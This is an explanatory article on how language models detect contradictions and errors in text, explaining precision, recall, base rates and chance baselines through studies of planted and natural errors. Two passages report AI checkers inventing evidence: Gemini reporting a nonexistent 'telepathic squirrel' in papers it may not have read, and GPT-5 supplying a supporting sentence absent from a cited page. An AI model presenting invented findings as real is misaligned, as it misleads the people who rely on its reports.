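# Why language models flag few contradictions: precision and recall in error detection

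## What it means to find a contradiction, and how success is counted

Researchers have asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a text contradicts itself. The models were often right when they answered yes, but they missed many contradictions.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, described this pattern for documents that a search system retrieves and passes to a model, though it had appeared before. How strong the pattern is depends on what counts as a contradiction, what the model had to do, and how many of the texts were faulty.

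### Contradictions and inconsistencies

A contradiction consists of two or more statements that cannot all be true together. *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) gives the example of "Jane and Tom are a married couple" and "Jane is Tom's sister." Strictly speaking, both could be true, since some of the Ptolemies of Egypt married their sisters. Such cases show why researchers who work with ordinary text use a looser standard than logicians do.

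de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, set out both standards. On the strict one, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. On the looser one, which they adopted, it is enough that the two are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. They therefore label "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" a contradiction, even though each could have sold a boat to the other.

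Some apparent clashes fail even the looser test. The statements have to concern the same thing, so a sentence that gives Pluto's moon a diameter of 25 miles does not conflict with one that gives Titan a diameter of 5,100 kilometres. An exception elsewhere in the text can also resolve an apparent conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a false flag raised against a rulebook for an AI model's behaviour. (A flag is a model's report of a specific contradiction or error.) The checking model reported that a permission to transform material contradicted the rulebook's bans on certain content. It missed that the passage granting the permission explicitly extends it to output that the bans would otherwise cover.

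Some contradictions appear only when three statements are taken together. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record that the committee has five members, that only members may vote, and that a motion passed by four votes to three. Any two of these statements are consistent, but all three can't be true because five members cannot cast seven votes. Gokul and colleagues call these conditional contradictions and treat them as a separate class. A checker that compares sentences two at a time will never find one. Checking every set of three quickly becomes a lot more work, since a text of 38 sentences contains 703 pairs and 8,436 triples.

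Inconsistency is the wider word. It covers contradictions, and also wrong sums, wrong cross-references and similar faults. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, give an example from a school district's enrolment figures:

| School level | Pupils, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|
| Pre-K | 180 |
| Elementary | 1,507 |
| Middle | 1,174 |
| Junior high | 838 |
| High school | 1,509 |
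| Total as printed | 5,155 |

In one example, the rows add up to 5,208. In another, a paragraph about part-time workers refers the reader to a table that lists occupations instead. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) sorts the faults in financial prose into eleven types, including conflicting dates, units and terminology.

An inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but not what. The logic chapter *Recognizing Inconsistency and Contradiction* explains that if one person says everyone has left the room and another points to someone still in it, at least one of them is mistaken. Similarly, the enrolment table does not show whether the total or one of the rows is wrong, so somebody has to ask the school district.

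### Three tasks that go by one name

Studies of error detection have tested models on at least three different tasks, and a model's score on one poorly predicts its score on the others.

The simplest task is to answer yes or no to whether a whole text contradicts itself. Li and colleagues gave several models this task with 449 documents that each contained one contradiction, planted by the researchers at a known location, and 442 documents that contained none. A model can correctly answer yes by luck, without having found the contradiction.

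Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, found a large gap between answering correctly that a text contains an error and finding the error. They joined the faulty documents in pairs, so that each text held two planted errors, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the text was inconsistent and which sentences clashed. The model answered yes for 88% of these texts but never quoted both planted sentences. Part of the reason is that it quoted about two sentences per text, which is just enough to document one clash. Yet even when each planted sentence was scored separately, the model had quoted only 35% of them. It also answered yes for 40% of the clean documents.

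A second task is to list every inconsistency in a document. Lovering and colleagues had financial experts insert one error into each of 375 test documents, mostly long financial and economic reports, and asked models to return all the inconsistencies they could find, each with the relevant passages and an explanation. GPT-5's lists included the planted error in 64% of the documents. A later update, Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), reports 76% for the newer GPT-5.5.

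A model's other flags may still be correct, because real documents contain errors that nobody planted. Planted errors let researchers measure how much a model misses, but to learn how often its flags are correct, somebody has to grade them by hand, and graders will not always agree. In the study by Lovering and colleagues, the financial experts gave the same verdict on only 58.8% of GPT-5's suggestions before they discussed their differences.

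In the third job, the model judges a single claim, answer or piece of code that someone else has selected. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested 12 models on answers written by other language models. The tool in *CASCADE* (2026) checks whether a piece of code is inconsistent with its documentation. It answers "no" whenever it cannot establish a clear inconsistency, so a "no" can mean either that the code is fine or that the check was inconclusive.

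The choice of task can affect results more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on the same collection with different instructions. Asked a plain yes-or-no question, it caught 8% of the faulty documents. Requiring it to support each yes with the contradictory sentences raised that to 39%. When told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five likeliest sentences, it included the planted one 70% of the time. This last test was easier because it involved no clean documents and five random picks would have included the planted sentence in 16% of cases.

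### Hits, misses and false alarms

In an invented example, a model checks 100 documents, 20 of which contain a contradiction. It flags ten, eight of them correctly.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document has a contradiction | 8 hits | 12 misses | 20 |
| Document has none | 2 false alarms | 78 correct silences | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Statisticians call the four outcomes true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The standard measures are all ratios of these counts:

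- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: hits divided by all flags, or 8/10 = 80%.
- Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of the errors present that the model flags: hits divided by hits plus misses, or 8/20 = 40%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of error-free items that the model flags: 2/80 = 2.5%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.53.

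The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector must have both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. An ordinary average would have given 0.60.

This invented model fits the pattern from the opening. Four out of five of its flags are right, so someone who reads only the flags will think well of it. The twelve misses are among the 90 documents that received a clean report, meaning the model said it found no contradiction or error. The table doesn't show whether the model missed them because it is poor at telling faulty texts from sound ones (low sensitivity) or because it requires a lot of evidence before it flags anything (a strict criterion).

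Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is less useful here. The model scores 86%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 80%.

False alarm rate and accuracy have no obvious meaning for the listing task. Both depend on the number of non-errors that a model correctly leaves off its list, which nobody can count. Studies of listing therefore mostly report precision and recall.

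### The base rate

The base rate is the share of the checked items that contain an error. In the example it is 20%. Recall depends only on the faulty documents, and the false alarm rate only on the sound ones, so neither has to change when the mix of documents does. Precision draws on both groups. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

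If the same model checks 1,000 documents of which only 40 are faulty, a base rate of 4%, its 40% recall yields 16 hits. Its 2.5% false alarm rate now applies to 960 sound documents and yields 24 false alarms. Precision is 16/40, or 40%, so most of the model's flags are now wrong even though its recall and false alarm rate have not changed.

The same thing happens with real models. Tan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.2 90B twice on the same 442 clean documents, combined first with 449 faulty documents and then with 224 texts made by joining those faulty documents in pairs. The false alarm rate was 25.4% both times because the clean documents hadn't changed. Recall fell slightly, from 61.6% to 58.6%. Precision fell from 70.4% to 51.4%, mostly because faulty texts made up a smaller share of the second set.

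This matters because test collections usually contain a much higher proportion of errors than the material people want to check. About half of the documents in the collection by Li and colleagues are faulty. De Marneffe and colleagues found few contradictions in existing sets of sentence pairs built to test inference, with 72 among 800 pairs (9%) in one set. The share is presumably lower still in carefully edited prose. Precision measured on a half-faulty collection will therefore tend to be higher than the same detector would achieve on the material people want to check.

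### What guessing would score

A detector that ignores the text and flags documents at random will, on average, have a precision equal to the base rate. If it flags ten of the original 100 documents, it will on average pick two faulty ones and eight sound ones, a precision of 20%. If it flags fifty, it will average ten hits and forty false alarms, which is again 20%. In the formula, a random detector's recall equals its false alarm rate, so the two cancel and only b is left. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that for classifiers in general the baseline for precision changes with the share of positive cases.

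A reported precision means little without the base rate, which is the share of documents that contain a contradiction. A precision of 50% is no better than chance if half the documents contain one, but far better than chance if only one in a hundred does. In the yes-or-no test by Li and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 reached a precision of 51.0% at a base rate of 50.4%, about what random guessing would achieve. GPT-4 reached 97.0% on the same documents, far above chance.

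Very low figures also need careful interpretation. In the model-specification study, a plain request to find inconsistencies produced 221 candidates, of which three survived a manual check, a precision of 1.4%. That is very poor for a person who has to read all 221, but it may still be better than picking combinations of rules at random if almost none of the combinations in the document conflict.

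F1 also has a chance level. A program that answers yes to everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b), or about 0.67 when half the documents are faulty. When Li and colleagues asked for a verdict together with evidence, Llama 2 said yes to nearly every document and had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4. Yet when the models correctly said yes, Llama 2 pointed to the right sentence 14.5% of the time and GPT-4 92.7% of the time.

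Low recall alone can push a detector's F1 below that of random guessing, even when nearly every flag is correct. In a collection where half the items contain errors, flagging items at random half the time gives 0.5 for precision, recall and F1. GPT-4's plain yes-or-no answers, with 97% precision and 8% recall, have an F1 of about 0.15. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* reports that its detectors often had a lower F1 than random baselines.

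## Experiments with planted contradictions

To measure recall, researchers plant contradictions in a text and count how many of them a model flags.

### Contradictions among retrieved documents

A search system may give a chatbot documents that disagree with each other. Gokul and colleagues tested whether a model would notice. They assembled 1,867 sets of documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection built on Wikipedia. They planted a contradiction in 1,167 of the sets (62.5%) and left the other 700 unchanged.

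Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the contradictions. For most of them, it picked a sentence from a document, reversed its meaning and extended the new sentence into a paragraph. The researchers put that paragraph either in the same document, creating a self-contradiction (491 sets), or elsewhere in the set, creating a pair contradiction (356 sets). For the 320 conditional contradictions, the model wrote three new documents that contradict each other only when all three are taken together. It worked from an example in which the Smith family always takes tropical holidays in winter according to one document, goes skiing every winter according to another, and takes only one holiday a year, always in winter, according to a third.

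The researchers then asked four models whether the documents contained conflicting information, yes or no. They used a basic prompt and a second one that also told the model to think step by step. In the table, the false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, and the last two columns are averages over two runs.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall, pair | Recall, self |
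|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, basic | 90.1% | 29.6% | 5.4% | 56.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 95.1% | 56.6% | 4.9% | 83.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, basic | 91.3% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 94.8% | 34.4% | 3.1% | 64.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 91.6% | 53.5% | 8.2% | 89.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 98.7% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 48.8% | 2.5% |
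| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 81.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 69.9% | 30.1% | 21.6% | 39.3% | 22.5% |

Precision exceeds recall in every row, usually by a wide margin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, a precision of 69.9% is only slightly better than the 62.5% that random flags would have on this collection. Gokul and colleagues' conclusion that all the models are very reliable when they flag a contradiction is therefore too generous to this one. Its 81.2% under the basic prompt rests on very few flags. The figures are consistent with 16 flags in 1,867 answers, 13 of them correct.

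Only two of the eight combinations were more accurate than a program that always answered yes, which would be right 62.5% of the time. These were Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning (71.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B without it (67.9%).

Instructing the models to think step by step helped both Claude models but badly hurt the larger Llama, whose recall fell from 53.5% to 19.8%. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 8.2% to 0.4%, as one would expect if the model had simply become less likely to answer yes.

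### Which contradictions the models missed

All the models did best on pair contradictions, and most did worst on self-contradictions. Gokul and colleagues place conditional contradictions in between, but their overall figures imply that Claude 3 Sonnet with the basic prompt found about 13% of conditional contradictions and 21% of self-contradictions.

The models' trouble with self-contradictions is surprising, because the examples printed in the paper are blatant. In one document, the basketball player Tyler Scott enters his league's all-time top five scorers on 26 February 2017, and in the next sentence he fails to do so on the same date. The wording of the question may be part of the reason. A model asked whether "the documents contain conflicting information" could reasonably look only for conflicts between documents. The researchers did not test another wording, so this is a guess.

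They did vary some other features of the contradictions:

- Models were mostly better at catching a contradiction of a document's most important sentence than of its least important one.
- Distance did little harm. With the basic prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet did 18.8 percentage points *better* when the two conflicting documents were far apart in the set. With step-by-step reasoning the difference was only 0.7 points.
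- Longer planted passages were slightly harder. Llama 3.3 70B detected 61.8% of those with up to 50 words and 53.4% of those with 151 to 200.

In a further test, the researchers told the models that a set contained a contradiction and asked which of the three types it was. The best score was 40.1%, lower than the 42% they would have got by always answering "self-contradiction".

Two human annotators also had trouble with some of this material. Of the 140 planted contradictions they looked at, they recognised 84 of the 100 self and pair contradictions but only 17 of the 40 conditional ones. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that their contradictions are subtle. They rechecked the 16 missed self and pair cases and confirmed that these were contradictory, but they report no such check for the 23 missed conditional cases. One of the conditional examples they print has the same text for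 its first and second documents, so the third cannot make them contradict each other. This may be a printing error, but it could also mean that some of the conditional cases aren't contradictions, in which case a model that answered no was right.

But bad conditional cases cannot explain the low recall. Without any conditional cases, Claude 3 Sonnet's recall with step-by-step reasoning rises only from 57% to about 61%, and Llama 3.3 70B's recall with the basic prompt rises only from 54% to about 57%.

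The age of the models is a bigger reservation. All four date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since.

### The earlier ContraDoc experiments

The pattern was already visible in 2023 in ContraDoc, a collection by Li and colleagues in which about half of the 891 documents contain a contradiction. GPT-4 wrote the contradictory statements into news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages, and human annotators confirmed that each one contradicted its document. When asked to answer yes or no to whether a document contained a contradiction, GPT-3.5 answered yes for only one. That answer was correct, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 0.2%.

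In the "judge then find" version of the task, a model that answered yes also had to quote the contradictory sentences. GPT-4 had a precision of 88% and a recall of 39%. Its recall falls to 36% if a yes counts only when the quotation includes the planted sentence.

The researchers gave the same task to people, with one reader for each of 75 faulty and 75 clean documents. The readers caught 36% of the faulty documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. GPT-4 caught 40% and wrongly flagged 9%. Evidently, people who don't know where to look also miss most planted contradictions, at least in documents of up to about 2,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

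Some kinds of contradiction were much easier to find than others. When GPT-4 was told that a document contained a contradiction and could name five suspicious sentences, it named the planted sentence in 88% of documents with conflicting numbers but only 50% of those with conflicting emotions.

### Newer models on short passages

By 2026 the gap between precision and recall had shrunk greatly on some tasks, especially those where the model only had to compare short pieces of text. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into such comparisons. The model is given one claim and one document at a time and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A simple rule then marks a claim as having conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

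They tried this on 2,293 claims drawn from existing datasets, 56% of which had conflicting evidence. Each cell gives precision first, then recall.

| Source of the conflict | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs: different things with the same name | 100% / 84.2% | 97.8% / 91.8% | 100% / 89.3% |
| ContraQA: passages rewritten to mislead | 100% / 90.6% | 99.7% / 81.6% | 100% / 88.9% |
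| MacNoise-NQ: false answers inserted | 95.4% / 88.3% | 88.7% / 91.5% | 84.4% / 86.2% |
| MacNoise-TQA: false answers inserted | 94.8% / 94.0% | 92.3% / 93.1% | 89.3% / 93.1% |
| ConflictingQA: web pages that disagree | 96.2% / 93.5% | 96.9% / 97.5% | 93.8% / 97.7% |

The old pattern of higher precision than recall still holds in the first two rows. In the others it is weak or absent, and in several cells recall is higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash shows almost no gap on MacNoise-TQA, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has higher recall than precision in all of the last three rows.

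These precision figures may overstate how well the models avoid false alarms. Except in ConflictingQA, the clean items consisted of one document that supported the claim and two about unrelated questions, so a model should easily recognize that they contain no conflict. In ConflictingQA, 82% of the items contain a conflict, so a model can have high precision despite frequent false alarms on the clean items. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 93.8% there, even though it raised a false alarm on 29% of the clean items.

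Recall is probably somewhat higher than measured. Liu and colleagues checked 50 errors by hand and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the original datasets.

### Invented code

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, tested whether models could spot invented code. They took code from public repositories and had Claude Sonnet replace one element with a plausible one that does not exist, such as a method or software package. They ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original worked and the altered version failed with the expected error. This left 1,951 pairs in seven programming languages. Running the code shows which version is faulty, so the labels are much more reliable than in most studies of text.

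Eight models judged each version separately. Recall ranged from 71.6% for GPT-4o mini to 93.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Precision was between 93.4% and 98.6% for five models and between 77.4% and 88.9% for the other three. Every model had higher precision than recall, though often only slightly. GPT-5.4, for example, rejected 3.8% of the working versions and accepted 13.5% of the faulty ones.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the test items. They first showed a larger pool of pairs to four models, and kept a pair if at least one model accepted the faulty version or at least two rejected the working one. This rule favours errors that models tend to miss, so recall would probably have been higher on a random sample of invented code.

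Accuracy also depended on the kind of error, and these models did best when the file itself contained the evidence. An undefined variable is the closest of the four kinds to a contradiction in a text, because the file shows that the name was never defined. Claude Opus 4.5 judged both versions correctly for 98.1% of those pairs, compared with 83.4% for imports of invented packages, where the model has to know which packages exist. The figures for GPT-5.2-Codex were 96.2% and 75.4%.

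### Legal citations

Showing a model the relevant evidence does not always help it find errors. Lawyers support a statement by citing a case, often with a page number. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them. The easy corruption replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the medium one replaced it with another case cited nearby in the same opinion, and the hard one kept the right case but changed the page number. The model had to judge whether the source supported the lawyer's statement, given the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page.

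Verma tested 14 model configurations. These are the results for five of them on court opinions:

| Model | False alarm rate | Recall, hard | Recall, medium | Recall, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 60.6% | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 13.1% | 59.8% | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 56.3% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 44.3% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
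| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 36.5% | 81.2% | 99.2% |

Across the 14 models, recall on the hard cases ranged from 36.5% to 60.6% for court opinions and from 51.5% to 82.7% for briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the old pattern most closely. It had the fewest false alarms in both collections, and its recall on hard cases was the lowest for court opinions and the second lowest for briefs. Verma does not report precision, but if half the citations had wrong page numbers, precision would be about 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 63% for GPT-4o.

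Many of the missed errors were clear-cut. In one case, a court had quoted an earlier ruling to say that statements must be read in context. Verma changed the page number in the citation so that it pointed to a passage about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In 92% of the hard cases that GPT-5 missed and that included a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a plain text search would have caught the error. Verma concludes that the models treated a shared topic as support.

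Telling the models to check the quoted words and the specific page raised recall on the hard court-opinion cases by 10 to 28 percentage points. It also raised every model's false alarm rate, by 1 to 24.5 points.

A few of the apparent misses may be correct judgements, because a wrong page can happen to support the statement. In a small sample, legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

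### When context is missing, or the model has to search

In *CLASH* (2026), As Sami, Tang and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in the personnel policies of a local government body. A search program picked out pairs of clauses that might conflict, and GPT-5.1 then judged each pair. When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, its precision was 73.6% and recall for the whole procedure was 81.0%. When it was also given the five clauses before and after each one, precision rose to 93.8% and recall fell to 76.0%. The extra text eliminated 24 of 29 false alarms, often because it contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict, but it also eliminated five correct flags. Of the 24 contradictions still missed, the search program had dropped eight before GPT-5.1 could judge them.

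Context had a similar effect in *TWIST* (2026), a test of whether models notice when a draft contradicts earlier conversation. Three models caught every contradiction when they saw only the relevant passages, but also became worse at leaving sound drafts alone.

The policy study contradicts Gokul and colleagues on whether self-contradictions are harder to detect. The models that read the surrounding clauses found 82% to 94% of the self-contradictions in the local government's policies but only 55% to 59% of the contradictions between two policies. For contradictions between policies, the researchers had reworded the planted clauses to match the host policy's vocabulary. When GPT-5.1 rejected a real contradiction, it was usually because it decided that the two clauses governed different situations. Contradictions within one document are therefore not inherently harder to detect, and how the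 researchers worded a contradiction may matter more than where they put it.

The pattern reversed when As Sami and colleagues dropped the search program and asked Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick to list every self-contradiction in a policy. Recall rose above 90%, but precision fell below 14%. The same models had been far more selective when judging one pair at a time. Asking a model to find all the contradictions in a document may well lead it to report some whether or not they exist.

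A model can even report errors in text it may not have read. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 21 of 36 planted errors when given one to seven papers at a time, but only 4 of 144 when given eight. With eight papers, it also reported absurdities, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that appeared in none of them. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so the failure may have come from the fetching. Its invented findings had the same format as its real ones.

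### The limits of planted errors

The drawback of planted errors is that they are artificial. According to a 2024 review that As Sami and colleagues cite, 87% of the conflicts in 46 studies of regulatory texts were synthetic.

It is unclear in which direction this biases the results. A sentence followed immediately by its negation is easier to spot than most human errors, while a conditional contradiction that two annotators cannot see may be harder to spot, or may not be a contradiction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) includes an audit of 50 contradictions that GPT-4.1 wrote for a test of automated peer review. Only 8% sounded obviously machine-written, but the paper still warns that the contradictions may not resemble genuine errors.

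One comparison suggests that real contradictions are harder to detect than artificial ones. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model that judged pairs of passages from PDF documents had a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 78.7%. The same model found 67.4% of a set of real contradictions from Wikipedia, and only 53.6% of those that took some reasoning to see. The two collections also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the drop in recall.

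Planted errors are also far too common in these tests, which inflates precision. Between half and two-thirds of the items in the collections by Gokul, Li, Liu and Erfanian and their colleagues were faulty. Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had a precision of 95% in the test by Gokul and colleagues, but this would have been about 33% if only 4% of the document sets had contained a contradiction.

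## Errors already present in real texts

To show that a model missed an error already present in a text, someone must first find the error, and nobody can be sure of having found every error in a long document. Researchers have dealt with this problem in several ways, and the method they choose has a large effect on the precision and recall they report.

### Mistakes in chatbot answers

The simplest way to study errors already present in real texts is to use texts short enough for experts to check every sentence. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* did this in 2024 with ReaLMistake, a set of 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The two models had to write maths problems that met a list of requirements, check claims against evidence, or answer factual questions, some based on a false premise. The researchers chose tasks they expected to be hard for the models, and about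 62% of GPT-4's answers and 80% of Llama 2's contained a mistake. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the answers, with a second person verifying each label.

Twelve models then judged whether each answer contained a mistake. Finding mistakes in the fact-checking answers is the closest task to contradiction detection, because the detector is given the claim, the evidence and the answer's reasoning and needs no outside knowledge. The table gives results for the 140 fact checks that GPT-4 wrote, 88 of which contained a mistake. The models' figures are averages over four prompts.

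| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 100% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 95.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| Random flags | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Human experts | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The older GPT-4 flagged no correct answers, but it caught only about six of the 88 mistakes. Llama 2 caught most of them by flagging around 117 of the 140 answers, and its precision was no better than chance. Among the other detectors, models that placed higher in a public ranking of chatbots tended to have higher precision and lower recall. The human experts, who judged a sample of 35 answers, did well on both precision and recall, so a careful reader could see the mistakes.

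GPT-4 may have caught fewer mistakes here because it was checking its own answers. The June 2023 version, which wrote the answers, caught 6.8% of the mistakes in its own fact checks and 25.8% of those in Llama 2's. The January 2024 version caught 11.9% of the mistakes in the June version's fact checks and 54.8% of those in Llama 2's. Llama 2's mistakes probably weren't simply easier to detect, since most of the other ten detectors showed no similar increase and Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse on Llama 2's mistakes than on GPT-4's.

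Even in 2024, recall was sometimes high. On the maths problems that Llama 2 wrote, the newer GPT-4 had a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 86.9%. But on the harder tasks, the researchers could not fix low recall by rewording the prompt or letting several models vote.

Later studies, which gave stronger models much longer texts, mostly found higher recall and lower precision than GPT-4 achieved on its own fact checks. Part of the drop in precision comes from the difference in tasks. Of GPT-4's fact checks, 63% were faulty, so flagging every one would have given 63% precision, whereas a model listing the errors in a long report has many chances to flag something that is correct.

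### Long reports and research papers

Lovering and colleagues studied both planted and natural errors. The 375 test documents in their collection, FIND, have a median length of 35,000 tokens, about as long as a short book, and a quarter of them exceed 78,000. Creating, annotating and reviewing each planted error took two hours on average. Just over half of the errors are numerical, such as a wrong sum, and most of the rest are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table.

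The table gives the share of planted errors flagged by three of the 11 models. The last column gives the precision of GPT-5's other flags, which graders checked by hand in 25 documents from each source.

| Source | Average length in tokens | GPT-5, recall | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall | Claude Sonnet 4, recall | GPT-5, precision of other flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 88% | 83% | 65.1% |
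| Credit analyses of bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 71% | 49% | 46.2% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 61% | 20% | 42.4% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% | 21% | 65.7% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% | 23% | 43.3% |
| Average | 63,000 | 64% | 61% | 39% | 52.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched the best models on the short labour reports but did much worse than they did on the long documents. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall fell by 2.6 percentage points with every additional 10,000 tokens, after allowing for the source and the type of error. This is a correlation, and longer documents may be harder for reasons other than their length. Lack of space for the answer does not explain the drop, since no model consistently used up its output allowance. The experts also put most of the errors in the first half of the document, so the test provides little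 evidence about errors near the end of a long text.

The precision figures are the more surprising result. Besides the planted error, about half of the inconsistencies GPT-5 reported in these professional documents were real, and the people who wrote and checked the documents had missed them.

Precision was higher still on 50 computational linguistics papers with no inserted errors. GPT-5 made 208 suggestions, 12 of which matched errors that the authors had corrected in a later version. Graders judged 136 (69%) of the other 196 to be real errors. One paper's results table listed a system with a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 of 63.66. These numbers can't all be right, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and must lie between them.

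Lovering and colleagues had chosen 25 of the papers because their authors had corrected at least one inconsistency in each, and they gave GPT-5 the uncorrected versions. The 12 matches are the papers in which GPT-5 found the known error, so its recall was 48%. With only 25 papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%.

Recall was far worse on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found errors during their work, mostly wrong sums in long tables. Confirming such an error requires combining 19 separate pieces of the document on average. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, finding five of the 45 (11%), and GPT-5 found three. Graders also reviewed all of the roughly 100 flags GPT-5 raised in 25 of these documents and judged half of them to be real errors, though hardly any were ones the analysts had found.

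Lovering and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a late draft of their own paper, in which they had planted one error. Only Gemini found it. Together the models also found five inconsistencies that the researchers had not known about, including a total computing time that did not match the time per document. After several runs with both models, the researchers still found another error themselves, an appendix table with its columns in the wrong order.

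### When graders disagree

All these precision figures depend on the graders, who could mark a flag as a real inconsistency, not an inconsistency, or unsure. The financial experts initially agreed only 58.8% of the time, and the two researchers who graded the papers agreed on 67.8% of the flags.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

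Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.31 for the experts and 0.38 for the researchers. The experts agreed on 59% of the flags after reading the documents. The kappa formula implies that they would have agreed on about 40% if they had handed out the same mix of grades at random.

The two expert graders disagreed on 41% of the flags, so reporting precision to decimal places makes it look much more certain than it is. Counting a flag as correct only if both graders independently call it real could give a precision up to 41 percentage points lower than counting it if either does. Lovering and colleagues had the graders discuss each disagreement until they agreed, which gives a single figure, but another pair of experts might have settled on a different one.

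Many of the disputed cases are probably remarks that are fair but not strictly correct. When the researchers counted flags that were otherwise helpful as well as those that were real, the average for FIND rose from 52.5% to 66.6% and the figures for the papers rose to over 90%. In their own draft, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the abstract's statement that the best models miss "almost half" of the errors, because GPT-5, with a recall of 64%, missed only 36%. The researchers graded this flag as helpful rather than real because they considered "almost half" a fair description. Many readers would consider the error real, and the phrase is still in the abstract that Lovering and colleagues published in July 2026.

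### Mistakes in published science

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, reported a much higher precision of 83.2%. Their checker uses GPT-5 first to list the objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and contradictions, and then to recheck each item and remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had no reported mistakes.

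To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, and reviewed all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263. Some of these were plain contradictions, such as a paper that gave the number of optimiser steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were more serious. In one case, the checker flagged a step in a proof, and the human reviewer then constructed a counterexample showing that the theorem was false.

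Many of the false alarms came from converting PDF files to text. In one paper, an error bound correctly shrank in proportion to 1/√n, but the conversion dropped the square root sign and GPT-5 flagged the result. Another paper used Z for something that most papers call p, and the checker reported an error even though the paper defined its notation.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 83.2%. The researchers graded the flags themselves, and they looked only at papers where the checker had already reported something serious. Precision may be lower in papers where it reported only minor problems.

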